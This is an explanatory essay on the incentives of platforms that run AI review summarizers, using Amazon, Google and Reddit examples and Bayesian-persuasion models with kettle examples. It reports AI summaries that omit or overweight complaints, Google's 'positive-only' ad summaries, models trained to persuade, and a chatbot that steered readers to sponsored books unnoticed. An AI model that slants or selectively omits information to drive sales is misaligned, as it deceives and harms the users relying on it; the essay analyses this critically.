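# Incentives of platforms that use AI to summarize information for their users

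## What is an AI summarizer, and how does its owner make money?

An AI summarizer condenses many reviews or web pages into a short text so that users don't have to read the originals. The platform that designs and runs it may be an online shop, travel site, search engine or chatbot. Amazon, Walmart, Best Buy, Yelp and the Apple and Google app stores have all adopted summaries of customer reviews, as Zhai and Ching note in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (2026), and show them above the reviews. Most of these platforms make money from what users do next, such as buying from a shop or clicking on an ad in a search engine. The owner of a summary may therefore gain by making it more persuasive than the reviews warrant. Economists study when that gain is large enough for the owner to act on, and what limits it.

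Amazon's review summarizer is the best documented. On 14 August 2023, Amazon began showing some American shoppers a short paragraph on their phones that summarized buyers' reviews. It called the feature review highlights and said it would help customers "determine at a glance whether a product is right for them". Shoppers could also tap buttons below the paragraph for attributes such as "ease of use" to see reviews that mentioned them. Amazon used only reviews from verified purchases, meaning the reviewer had bought the product through its store.

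### From reviews to a paragraph

*Going beyond AI assistants*, a May 2025 post from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, lists the parts of the system. Older machine-learning methods pick out keywords and classify sentiment, and a small language model writes the text. This model is cheaper to run than the models behind chatbots. Zhai and Ching describe the steps in order, drawing on that post and on press and industry accounts.

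1. Software searches all the reviews of a product for themes that many of them share, such as noise level or ease of installation.
2. A second program takes the reviews that mention a theme, scores each mention as positive or negative, and combines the scores into one label. Shoppers see a green check mark for a positive theme, an orange minus sign for a negative one and gray for neutral.
3. The small language model turns the list of themes and labels into a paragraph.

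Amazon runs these steps in batches, stores the result, and updates it as new reviews arrive. According to this account, the language model works from themes and average sentiments, so the earlier steps determine most of what the paragraph it writes can contain.

Suppose an electric kettle has 100 written reviews, 70 favorable and 30 unfavorable. The software finds three common themes. Twenty-two reviews mention how fast the kettle boils, and 20 of those praise its speed. Thirteen mention its looks, 12 of them favorably. Ten mention the lid, and eight of those complain that it sticks. Five reviews mention two themes each, so these 45 mentions come from 40 reviews.

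The first way the summary can differ from its sources is by counting only some of the reviews. Sixty of the kettle's reviews mention none of the three themes, so they are left out. If 32 of the remaining 40 are favorable, the summary reflects a group that is 80% happy, while buyers as a whole are 70% happy, even though no review was misquoted. The kettle's numbers are realistic. Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 Amazon products in September 2025 and divided keyword mentions by total reviews. The ratio averaged 0.33 for products Amazon sells itself and 0.45 for products from other sellers. Since a review with two keywords counts twice, the share of separate reviews behind a typical summary must be the same or lower.

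Other platforms set different limits on the reviews they summarize. ResellerRatings, a company that collects reviews of online stores, shows a summary only if a store has at least five reviews from the past twelve months, and it uses at most about 100 reviews. A store with thousands of reviews therefore gets a summary of a small sample, and the summary's content depends on how the company picks that sample.

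The designers also decide how much weight each theme gets. They could defend allowing one sentence per theme, in which case the sticking lid takes up a third of the kettle's paragraph, although only eight in 100 buyers complained about it. They could also defend including only the two most common themes, which would leave the lid out.

The last step is choosing the wording. The same ten reviews give some support to "some customers report a sticking lid", "customers dislike the lid" and "opinions on the lid differ", but each would have a different effect on someone about to buy a kettle.

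### What Bloomberg found in 2023

Four months after the launch, Bloomberg's reporters compared dozens of Amazon's summaries with the reviews beneath them (*Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*, carried by The Star). The summary for an eight-pack of mason jars, which had 4.5 stars from more than 3,000 ratings, included a sentence about rusting lids, though just 16 customers had complained of rust. A backpack had 4.7 stars from 21,315 ratings, and its summary left out the cheap straps that more than 900 customers had complained about.

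The rust complaint came from about half a percent of the customers who rated the jars, and the strap complaint came from more than 4% of those who rated the backpack. Both shares would be higher among written reviews, since many ratings are stars without text. Amazon's system included the rust complaint, which was roughly eight times rarer, and left out the strap complaint. Someone who read only the two paragraphs would have concluded that the jars had a known fault and the backpack had none.

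A board game with a 4.7-star rating had the same problem as the jars. Four reviews could be read as criticizing its ease of use, but that criticism took up about a third of the three-sentence summary. Another summary mistakenly described an inversion table, which people hang from to relieve back pain, as a desk. Bloomberg picked out a handful of cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show how much weighting alone can skew a summary, even when every complaint in it is real.

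These cases are now three years old, and Amazon has since developed the feature. In November 2025, Amazon described a summary that draws only on customer reviews and updates as new ones come in. Shoppers who click on an aspect of the product see how many customers mentioned it, how many of those comments were positive or negative, and direct quotations. This helps them catch bad weighting, since one click would show that 16 people complained about rust, but only if they click. In 2023, Bloomberg found that shoppers had to press a "smell" button to learn that seven reviewers had mentioned the odor of some tennis balls, which had more than 4,300 ratings.

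In May 2026 Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, an assistant that replaced its earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus. It puts AI-written overviews on product pages and also at the top of search results, where shoppers can read about a whole category before they choose a product to look at.

### Four ways to earn

The owner of a summarizer may take a commission (a share of each sale made through the platform), sell advertising, charge a subscription, or sell its own goods. Amazon does all four. Its annual report for 2025 shows revenue of $269.3 billion from its online stores, $172.2 billion from services to outside sellers, $68.6 billion from advertising and $49.6 billion from subscriptions. Store revenue includes the full price of physical goods that Amazon sells itself, while the seller figure covers only the commissions, shipping and other fees that sellers pay Amazon, so the two can't be compared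 directly. Outside sellers accounted for 61% of the units sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Amazon's quarterly results.

Suppose an outside seller offers the kettle for $40 and Amazon's commission is 15%, a made-up but plausible figure. Amazon earns $6 when someone buys the kettle and nothing when someone reads about the lid and leaves. Amazon therefore has an incentive to show summaries that lead to sales, especially of more expensive products. This incentive is limited because a buyer who hates the lid may return the kettle.

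If Amazon buys the same kettle for $32 and sells it itself, it earns $8, so it now has a financial interest in which kettle the shopper picks. Economists use the term "steering" for a platform directing users toward options that earn it more money over options that suit them better. An overview at the top of search results is a natural place to do this.

Advertisers pay for attention or clicks, often whether or not a purchase follows. An owner that makes its money from ads therefore wants a summary that keeps people on the page or sends them to an advertiser, and has less reason to care whether they end up with a good product. Advertisers may also want to pay to have their products included in the summary. Reddit launched Reddit Reviews in November 2026 to turn user discussions of about 10,000 products into AI-written reviews. Businesses cannot pay for product placement there, according to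 *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews* (Oberoi, 2026). Reddit still sells advertising elsewhere on the site.

Subscriptions align the owner's interests most closely with the reader's. A subscriber who regrets three purchases in a row may not renew, so each bad recommendation could lose the owner money. This effect is slow, though, and a subscriber may never connect a bad purchase to a summary.

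A company that earns money in all these ways has all these incentives at once, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is strongest. Amazon reports operating profit by region and for its cloud business, but not for commissions, ads or memberships. Its public statements mention both helping customers decide and increasing sales. At the launch it wrote that it wanted customers to feel confident in their decisions "even if that decision is not to make the purchase". When Bloomberg asked about errors, a spokesperson replied that the highlights helped customers find what they wanted and were "leading to increased sales for sellers". In 2025 the company reported that customers who used Rufus were over 60% more likely to buy. That figure is weak evidence of persuasion, since people who question a shopping assistant are probably already closer to buying, but it does suggest that Amazon considers sales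 when it judges these tools.

### Chosen distortion and by-products

From here on, distortion means a systematic gap between what a summary leads readers to believe and what the underlying material supports, whether or not anyone intended it. For the kettle, that material is the reviews. Reviews have biases of their own, so a summary could match them perfectly and still mislead readers about the kettle. *Online Reviews* (Bondi and Rossi, 2026) traces these biases to who chooses to write, what buyers expected beforehand, and fake reviews, among other causes.

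Some platforms distort summaries because doing so makes them money. The clearest openly declared case comes from Google, which in 2026 published a help page on AI-written review summaries inside search ads. The page describes the summaries as "positive only", and Google shows them when it predicts that the ad will perform better, as Rijo reports in *Google AI writes positive-only review summaries into Search ads in 4 markets* (2026). Google designed these summaries to be one-sided, reporting strengths and leaving out weaknesses. It also promises "grounding", which means tying the text to real source documents, but grounding does not control which reviews are selected. Every phrase could come from a genuine review while the summary as a whole conceals that most customers were unhappy. Google does not say whether a business with poor ratings can still get a summary drawn from its few happy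 customers.

Other distortion is a by-product of how the summarizer works. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) had four language models summarize Amazon reviews with no sale at stake, and some summaries still changed the reviews' tone. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in about 6 to 7% of summaries by the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo models and 21% by the much smaller Phi-3-mini. Those models are several generations old, so the rates may differ for current ones. The shift toward neutral still suggests a by-product rather than a sales tactic, because a shop trying to sell would hardly choose to tone down praise. Zhai and Ching describe a by-product with the opposite effect, in which the summarizer gives extra weight to fake reviews because it looks for common themes.

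The Bloomberg cases look like by-products too. Leaving the backpack's straps out of the summary may have helped sales, but exaggerating the jars' rust and the board game's difficulty can only have hurt sales and therefore Amazon's revenue.

Accidental distortion is harder to tell from deliberate distortion when a company tests several versions of a summary on live shoppers and keeps the winner. AWS lists continual testing of this kind among the methods it uses across Amazon's AI applications, but doesn't say which measure decides the winner for review highlights. If the measure were sales, a version that made the product sound better than the reviews do could win even if nobody at the company intended that. The distortion would begin as a by-product, but would become deliberate if the company learned that the summary was more positive than the reviews and kept it for the revenue. Better engineering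 can fix a by-product, and the platform may welcome the help, but a deliberate distortion will last until it stops being profitable or someone forbids it.

### Two standards of accuracy

One of the two main ways researchers judge summaries is by proportional coverage, meaning how well the balance of opinion in the summary matches that in the sources. In *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of language models with some parameters removed, human raters were told to prefer the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions was closest to that of the reviews. *REFER* (2025) automates a similar check, using one AI agent to count how often opinions occur in the sources and another to compare the summary with that count.

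A summary's fairness can depend on whether one counts reviews or distinct opinions. Suppose the kettle's 70 favorable reviews contain ten distinct compliments, and its 30 unfavorable ones contain ten distinct complaints. A summary with seven compliments and three complaints matches the 70–30 split among reviews, but it covers 70% of the distinct compliments and only 30% of the distinct complaints. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) would label it as leaning positive, since its instructions give that label even to a summary that covers 70% of the positive opinions and 60% of the negative ones. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) applied both kinds of count to the same data and got very different fairness results.

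The other standard is whether the summary helps the reader make a decision. One of the scoring questions in *OpinioRAG* (2025), a system for summarizing very large sets of reviews, is whether the summary would "help a potential customer make a reasonable decision."

The two standards often agree, but they conflict over rare, serious problems. Suppose two of the kettle's 100 reviewers write that the handle came off while the kettle was full of boiling water. Their proportional share of a 50-word summary is one word, so a summary could leave them out and still meet the standard of proportional coverage. It would be a badly flawed summary by the standard of usefulness, because almost any buyer would want to know about the handle before anything else on the page. Proportional coverage would also give more space to the 12 compliments on the kettle's looks, which tell shoppers little that the photograph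 doesn't.

Travel sites may already have produced cases like this. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI wants to summarize it all* that TripAdvisor's summaries described unsafe hotels as "spotless" and "friendly". If most guests did find the rooms clean and the staff kind, those words could summarize the reviews accurately and still be a poor guide to choosing a hotel.

Usefulness is harder to check than proportional coverage, which anyone with the reviews can test by counting once they have decided what to count. Testing usefulness requires judging who is reading and which mistakes would hurt that reader most, so a platform that prefers to leave out a complaint can argue that few of its customers would have cared.

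## How can a summary sway readers who know the platform wants a sale?

Shoppers who know that a platform wants a sale will discount its praise, but they will still act on it if it is right often enough. Economists can calculate how often is enough using information design, the branch of economics that studies how someone who controls what others learn would use that control to influence their actions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the field's basic model. A sender fixes a rule for which message to send in which circumstances. The reader knows the rule and what the sender wants, and draws correct inferences from each message. The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather for a judge, but the same numbers apply to a shop.

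### Sixty sales from thirty good kettles

Suppose a shop offers 100 models of kettle at $40 each, and one shopper looks at each. Thirty are good and worth $60 to a buyer, and the other 70 are bad and worth $20. Shoppers know these proportions but can't tell good from bad on their own. A good kettle leaves the buyer $20 better off and a bad one $20 worse off, so a shopper buys only if the chance that her kettle is good is at least 0.5. The shop earns a $6 commission on each sale.

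Without a summary, the chance that a kettle is good is 0.3, and nobody buys. If an honest summary praises the 30 good kettles and criticizes the 70 bad ones, the shop makes 30 sales and earns $180.

The shop can sell more by also praising some of the bad kettles. If it praises a share x of them, it praises 30 + 70x kettles in total. Of these, 30 are good, so the chance that a praised kettle is good is 30/(30 + 70x). Shoppers keep buying praised kettles as long as this chance is at least 0.5, which means x can be at most 3/7. At x = 3/7, the shop praises 30 good kettles and 30 bad ones, makes 60 sales and earns $360. Sixty percent of shoppers buy, even though they all know the shop's rule and know that only 30% of the kettles are good.

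Shoppers as a group are no better off with this summary than with none. Thirty of them gain $20 each, another 30 lose $20 each, and 40 don't buy a kettle, so their total gain is zero. An honest summary would have given them $600, so the shop's extra $180 costs its customers more than three times as much.

The summary is informative, since praise raises the chance that a kettle is good from 0.3 to 0.5, and criticism means it is certainly bad, because the shop never criticizes a good kettle. But the shop adds just enough false praise to leave a shopper who reads praise indifferent between buying and not buying, so the information never makes her better off. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features hold well beyond this example. A reader who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is the right choice, and a reader who takes an action the sender prefers is usually indifferent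 between it and another action.

### The general problem

Two constraints limit any sender who faces readers like these. The first is that a reader's belief after reading, averaged over all the messages she might receive, must equal her belief before. In the kettle shop, 60% of shoppers end up at 0.5 and 40% end up at zero, which averages to their starting belief of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A shop can't make everyone more hopeful, because a message that raises some shoppers' hopes requires another that lowers the hopes of the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct reasoning imposes no other restriction on what readers can come to believe.

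The other constraint is that readers must want to do what the message suggests. The sender loses nothing by sending only recommendations, such as "buy" and "don't buy", provided that a reader who knows the rule for choosing them finds each one worth following. A real summary contains far more, but the shop's sales depend only on whether it amounts to a recommendation to buy.

Write μ for the reader's belief that the product is good, μ₀ for her belief before reading, and v(μ) for what the platform expects to earn from a reader with belief μ. The best rule then earns

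V(μ₀) = max E[v(μ)], over all spreads of belief with E[μ] = μ₀.

V is the concave envelope of v, the lowest curve that never bends upward and never falls below v. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of v's graph. If a sale counts as 1, v for the kettle shop is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. V rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so it equals 2μ over that range. At μ₀ = 0.3, this gives the 60% found above.

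The graph also shows when persuasion can't raise sales. If 60 of the 100 kettles were good, every shopper would buy without any summary. An honest summary would cut sales from 100 to 60, so the shop would do best with one too vague to tell shoppers anything. For products that people already expect to like, the profitable distortion is to leave out the faults. The shop's gain also depends on all shoppers starting to buy at the same level of belief. If they instead vary evenly, so that 30% would buy at a belief of 0.3, 50% at 0.5, and so on, then v is a straight line, the string lies flat along it, and every rule, including complete honesty, brings in the same sales.

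A platform wouldn't need to work out mathematically what to disclose. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to change another model's opinions and scored them on how far those opinions moved. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 moved opinions further, and adapted what they disclosed in ways that resembled the theory's predictions. Cheng and You also trained a small model by rewarding successful persuasion, and it performed comparably to much larger ones. The readers in these experiments were models and the topics were debates rather than products, but a summarizer that a company tunes on sales would be learning from a similar reward.

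### What a careful reader can gain

The kettle shoppers gain exactly nothing partly because they have only one thing to find out. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI that advises a reader on many yes-or-no questions at once. The reader wants to answer as many as possible correctly. The AI has all the answers, and its objective is to get her to say yes as often as possible. They prove that when the AI follows the rule that best serves this objective, the reader's expected number of correct answers is at most 3/2 of what it would be without the AI's help.

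Their proof also gives a sharper limit. If the reader would get R of n questions right on her own, she gets at most (n + R)/2 right with the AI's help. An honest adviser would have raised her score to n, so the persuasive one provides at most half of that improvement, and often none. When the answers are unrelated, the AI can adjust the reader's belief about each one separately, as the shop did with its kettles, and she gains nothing. When the answers are linked, the AI can't always change one belief without revealing something about another answer. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six linked questions in which the reader scores 39/31 of her unaided result, about 26% better.

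These limits apply to what a reader can gain and don't cap what she can lose. A reader who reasons correctly about the platform's rule does at least as well on average as she would by ignoring the summary, so she loses only the help an honest summary would have provided. She can lose more only if she is wrong about the rule, either because the platform has changed it or because she never thought about it.

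### Does a platform have commitment?

The kettle shop earns its $360 only if it sticks to praising 30 bad kettles. Once shoppers buy whatever it praises, each additional bad kettle it praises would bring in another $6, so without a constraint it would praise all 70. Shoppers who expected this would learn nothing from praise, their belief would stay at 0.3, and sales would fall to zero. The shop therefore needs what economists call commitment, the ability to fix its message rule in advance and stick to it.

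Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is realistic. The law requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favors the accused. Schools set grading policies before they know how each student will do, and medical researchers register clinical trials before they enroll patients. An AI summarizer is most like the grading policy, because one system with one set of instructions writes about millions of products, and nobody at the company decides what to write about a particular kettle. People can also learn how reliable its praise is. A shopper who has bought a dozen well-reviewed products has some idea, and a researcher who compares thousands of summaries with their reviews could estimate it closely.

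But a school can't easily change its grading policy in secret, whereas a platform can replace its AI model, rewrite the instructions or change how it picks themes without telling anyone. The continual testing that AWS describes suggests that such systems do change often, so what shoppers learned from last year's summaries may be out of date. A platform is therefore only partly committed to its way of summarizing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication earns the sender more than the full commitment in their model, so weaker commitment can reduce the 60 sales but not increase them. Economists have worked out the size of the reduction under several assumptions.

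### When commitment is weak

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, assume that the announced rule applies only some of the time. With a fixed probability, the sender overrides it and sends whatever message suits it best, and readers can't tell when this has happened. The kettle shop always praises the kettle when it overrides its rule. If it does so a quarter of the time, it can still make 60 sales, but its rule must praise only about 24% of bad kettles to keep the overall share of bad kettles praised at 3/7. If overrides reach 3/7 of cases, the rule must never praise a bad kettle. Beyond that point, no rule can make the praise persuasive, and sales drop abruptly from 60 to zero.

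Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse can occur in any setting where persuasion benefits the persuader. Before that point, lower credibility can help readers. In their main example, a firm chooses between a large investment, a small one and none after reading a central bank's report that the government may have tampered with. When tampering is impossible, the government commissions a partly informative report that leaves the firm no better off than it would be with no report. When tampering happens a third of the time, the firm will make the large investment only if the untampered report is fully honest. The government therefore commissions an honest report, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Kettle shoppers who can only buy or not buy gain nothing at any level of credibility, but a shopper who is also choosing between a cheap and an expensive model might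 do better with a platform she only partly trusts than with one she trusts fully.

Whether readers can believe a summary also depends on how the platform earns its money. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that readers can observe only the overall share of products a sender praises, so the sender can cheat unnoticed as long as that share stays the same. The kettle shop could criticize all 30 good kettles and praise 60 of the 70 bad ones, and the number praised would still be 60. On a flat $6 commission it has no reason to cheat this way, since it would make the same number of sales. Lin and Liu show that under this assumption, any message rule is believable whenever the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality.

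Now suppose the shop stocks the bad kettles itself and earns $8 on each, against $6 in commission on the good ones. The swap becomes profitable, shoppers expect it, and the shop can't credibly tell them anything useful. Lin and Liu reach the same result for a used-car dealer who would rather keep the good cars. If returns of bad kettles cost the shop enough, the swap would lose money and the original rule would hold. By this reasoning, a platform that steers shoppers toward products with higher margins puts the credibility of all its summaries at risk, while one that earns a flat commission can be both persuasive and believable. Shoppers would still need a way to learn what share of the summaries praise a product.

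AI also makes it easy for a platform to cheat by generating many drafts of a summary and publishing the most flattering. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies senders who choose which test result to disclose, and finds conditions under which they still get the full persuasion payoff because readers allow for the selection. Readers can do this only if they have a fair idea of how much selection goes on, and few shoppers could guess how many drafts a platform generated. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that when readers are unsure whether a sender ran further investigations and hid them, the sender's payoff can stay below the commitment level in every equilibrium.

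### Reputation as a substitute

Platforms also have a reputation to protect. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) models an online seller who meets a new customer each period, and each customer can read past customers' reviews. A third of the goods are good, and customers again buy only if they think the chance that a good is good is at least 50%. If the seller could commit in advance to how often he lies, he would lie about half of the bad goods and sell two-thirds of the time. Without that commitment, he would lie every time unless customers who see that he lied ignore him for long enough that he loses at least as much in sales as the lie earned. Lying therefore brings him no net profit, and on average he earns only what an honest seller would, from one sale in three. If reviews are right only 90% of the time, his average falls to about 0.30 sales per customer, because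 customers sometimes punish him when he told the truth.

The seller would do better with a cruder record. Best and Quigley describe a review aggregator that shows customers only a good or bad rating. It tests the seller's record after long periods, and customers don't know when each period ends. The seller then gets close to the two-thirds he would get with commitment, and customers gain nothing. *Persuasion for the long run*, the later journal version, states in its abstract that coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without cost to the sender. For AI summaries, this suggests that a simple accuracy badge could help a platform keep distorting profitably, while a full public history of its errors would remove the profit.

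Best and Quigley support their case with evidence from finance. In 2002, an American industry body made brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 42%, and share prices responded more strongly to the ones that remained. The theory predicts this combination of rarer praise and greater trust in it, though analysts may have had other reasons for caution so soon after a stock market crash.

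### Readers who take summaries at face value

So far every reader has been sophisticated, meaning she allows for the platform's motive. Naive readers take a summary at face value. In the kettle shop, they buy whatever the shop praises, no matter how much it praises.

| Share of bad kettles praised | Sales to 100 sophisticated readers | Sales to 100 naive readers | Naive readers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
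| None | 30 | 30 | $600 |
| 3/7 | 60 | 60 | $0 |
| All | 0 | 100 | −$800 |

A shop with only naive shoppers would praise everything, and they would lose $8 each on average. If naive and sophisticated shoppers see the same summaries, the shop can either follow the 3/7 rule and make 60 sales per 100 shoppers, or praise everything and sell only to the naive. Praising everything sells more once over 60% of shoppers are naive. Below that level, the shop follows the 3/7 rule, so the presence of sophisticated shoppers protects naive ones from the worst losses. Above it, sophisticated shoppers ignore the praise and buy nothing, but they are no worse off because they gained nothing under the 3/7 rule either.

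One large experiment suggests that many people are more naive than skeptical about a platform's motives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalog. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine placed those books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, barely above chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the chatbot group noticed any bias. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books, and 55.5% still chose one.

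This experiment doesn't measure naivety directly. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, following the chatbot's advice did readers little harm on average, and a sophisticated reader might reasonably have followed it. Participants in the promoted group were also about as willing as others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. But readers can't allow for a sponsor's motive unless they notice there is one, and more than three-quarters of the group didn't. A fixed paragraph above the reviews may be less persuasive than a chatbot, which can answer objections and tailor its pitch.

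### What a reader infers from an omission

Summaries also influence readers by what they leave out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has every feature of a case and shows a person only a few of them, all truthfully. A naive reader updates on the features she sees and assumes the rest are average. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those features, and so learns from the ones it left out.

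Suppose half of all kettles have a good lid, half boil quickly, and the two are unrelated. The summary is accurate but has room for only one feature. It mentions the lid if the lid is good, and otherwise reports the boiling speed. A sophisticated reader who sees "boils quickly" knows that the lid is bad. A naive reader thinks the lid has an even chance of being good, so she overestimates the lid of every kettle whose summary mentions speed, which is half of them.

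Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily worse with naive readers than the best rule for naive readers, and vice versa. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly because the best rule for sophisticated ones can be too hard to compute. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the error of readers' estimates by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 available features, because readers who reason imperfectly can draw wrong conclusions from extra facts.

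Their model assumes that the designer wants readers to decide well, but they point out that a designer with other aims could mislead readers by leaving out what matters most, without misstating anything. Naive readers are easier to mislead this way because they draw no conclusion from a missing complaint. The research also implies that a one-sided summary isn't proof of bad intent, since an honest designer with limited space would sometimes omit things too.

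### Products that look better than they are

Readers who reason well about most things may still fail to realize how much a platform knows. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models this. A platform offers a user one product at a time. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their appeal hides their faults until the gloss wears off. The platform uses data from similar customers to identify the glossy products. Users know that such products exist, but not that the platform can identify them, so they infer nothing from which product it offers.

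Suppose a good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of the products are good, a quarter are bad but glossy, and a quarter are bad without gloss. A user who has tried a product for a long time without trouble can rule out that it is bad without gloss. If gloss never wears off, her belief that the product is good rises toward 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. The platform can then charge her up to about 0.67, even if it deliberately chose a glossy product that is worth nothing to her.

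The outcome depends on how long the gloss lasts. When it wears off quickly, pushing glossy products earns little before the user finds out, so the platform uses its knowledge to steer her toward better ones, and both end up better off than if the platform had known nothing. When the gloss lasts, the platform favors glossy products, and its profit rises while the user does worse. For example, a kettle buyer discovers a sticking lid on the first morning, so a shop gains little by hiding it. Hiding a heating element that fails after 14 months is far more profitable.

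Acemoglu and colleagues model the choice of products and prices but not summaries, though a summarizer would fit naturally into their model. It processes reviews from people who have owned the product for a year, so it can tell a buyer about the failed heating elements from the start or leave them out. Leaving them out preserves the glossy period for the next customer, which mentioning them would shorten.

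When gloss lasts and users begin with similar expectations of every product, adding one more product to a large enough range lowers users' welfare and raises the platform's profit, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy product to offer. All the harm in the model arises because users infer nothing from the platform's choice of what to offer. If they took any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation, the platform couldn't profit from what it knows. It also couldn't use that knowledge to help them, since they would be just as suspicious when it steered them away from a bad product.

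## When does distortion raise the platform's profit?

The kettle shop doubled its sales by praising as many bad kettles as good ones, but its price stayed at $40. Shoppers who doubt the shop's praise will pay less for the kettles it recommends. A seller that can change its price therefore has to choose between selling more kettles and charging more for each.

### Fixed and flexible prices

Suppose a good kettle is worth $100 to a buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. We ignore production costs for now. As before, 30 of the 100 kettles are good. At a fixed price of $50, honest summaries again lead to 30 sales and inflated ones to 60, so inflating the summaries doubles revenue per shopper from $15 to $30.

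The shop can now choose its price. A buyer who reads honest praise knows the kettle is good and will pay $100. If half the praised kettles are bad, she will pay only $50. After a vague summary, she still sees a 30% chance that the kettle is good, so she will pay $30.

| Summaries | Revenue per shopper at a fixed $50 | Best price | Revenue per shopper at the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $15 | $100 | $30 |
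| Inflated | $30 | $50 | $30 |
| Vague | $0 | $30 | $30 |

When the price is flexible, the extra sales from inflated praise lower the price by exactly enough to cancel the gain. So if inflating the praise costs the shop anything, the shop earns more by being honest.

Berman, Zhao and Zhu (2021) model this trade-off in *When (not) to Persuade Consumers*. They assume that a fully honest message is free and that the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the share of bad products praised. In the kettle example, praising a share x of the bad kettles would cost $50x² per shopper. At a fixed price of $50, the shop would praise 35% of the bad kettles, below the 3/7 (about 43%) that shoppers would tolerate, and earn about $21 per shopper after this cost. With a flexible price, it would praise none of them.

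That assumption about costs is debatable for an AI summarizer, since accurate summaries may cost a company more to produce than flattering ones. Production costs give a stronger reason for honesty. If each kettle costs $20 to make, honest summaries yield a profit of 30 × $80 = $2,400 from 100 shoppers, while inflated ones yield 60 × $30 = $1,800. The $600 difference is the cost of making 30 worthless kettles. A seller that charges buyers the full value they expect from a product also bears the loss on every product worth less than it cost to make.

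Berman and colleagues find that if even a bad product is worth more to buyers than it costs the seller, a single seller does best by giving no information and selling to everyone at a lower price. Inflated praise is not the best choice whether or not this condition holds.

### A platform paid from revenue

The seller pays for the worthless kettles, but a platform that takes a commission on the sale price does not. Suppose a bad kettle is worth $10 instead of nothing, the platform takes 15% of the price, and the seller sets the price and pays the $20 production cost. The results for 100 shoppers are:

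| Summaries | Price | Sales | Platform's commission | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $100 | 30 | $450 | $1,950 |
| Inflated | $55 | 60 | $495 | $1,605 |
| Vague | $37 | 100 | $555 | $1,145 |

The platform gains $105 by moving from honest to vague summaries and the seller loses $805, even though the price is flexible and every shopper reasons correctly. The seller would be willing to pay the platform more than $105 to keep the summaries honest, but a platform that charges one commission rate for a whole category has no simple way to collect that payment.

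When a platform sells its own stock, it bears the production or wholesale cost, so this conflict disappears. Amazon sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, so its reasons for inflating a summary could differ between two kettles on the same page.

### Flexible prices and naive readers

Berman and colleagues assume that all buyers are sophisticated, but naive buyers would pay $100 for any praised kettle. In the earlier case where bad kettles are worth nothing and production is free, a shop that praises everything earns $100 per shopper instead of $30 if every shopper is naive. Each buyer then loses $70 on average, compared with $20 at the fixed price of $50. Flexible prices therefore protect sophisticated buyers but increase the losses of naive ones.

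They also make distortion profitable when fewer shoppers are naive. The shop can charge naive shoppers $100 each, while honesty earns $30 per shopper, so praising every kettle earns more than honesty once over 30% of shoppers are naive. At a fixed price, the threshold is 60%. This assumes that naive shoppers don't become suspicious when every kettle is both praised and expensive.

Persuasion can also change how much people want a product without changing what they believe about its quality. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study a designer who pays to influence individual buyers' valuations before a monopolist sets the price. Targeted persuasion can leave consumers much worse off or much better off than advertising that treats everyone alike. It could help them, for example, by raising the valuations of people who were nearly willing to buy, which may make it profitable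 for the seller to keep the price low for everyone.

### Two sellers side by side

Most shoppers compare several kettles, so Berman and colleagues add a second seller. Its product is good or bad independently of the first seller's, and each shopper buys at most one product.

Suppose the price is fixed at $50 and each seller inflates its praise as far as shoppers will tolerate, so each kettle is praised 60% of the time. Out of 100 shoppers, 36 see both kettles praised and choose at random, and each seller makes 42 sales. If one seller becomes slightly more honest, shoppers trust its praise slightly more, so all 36 choose its kettle and its sales rise to almost 60. Its rival then has the same reason to become even more honest.

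Berman and colleagues conclude that this rivalry makes both sellers fully honest. Their proof shows that two inflating sellers would undercut each other, but it doesn't cover a seller who inflates against an honest rival. In the kettle example, that seller gains by praising about a quarter of its bad kettles. It loses the shoppers who see both kettles praised, but wins more of those for whom the rival's kettle is bad. It sells to 33 shoppers instead of 25.5 and earns $13.50 per shopper after persuasion costs, compared with $12.75 for honesty. If 35% of kettles were good instead of 30%, the same strategy would earn less than honesty. Competition at fixed prices therefore weakens the incentive to inflate, but removes it only when good products are common enough.

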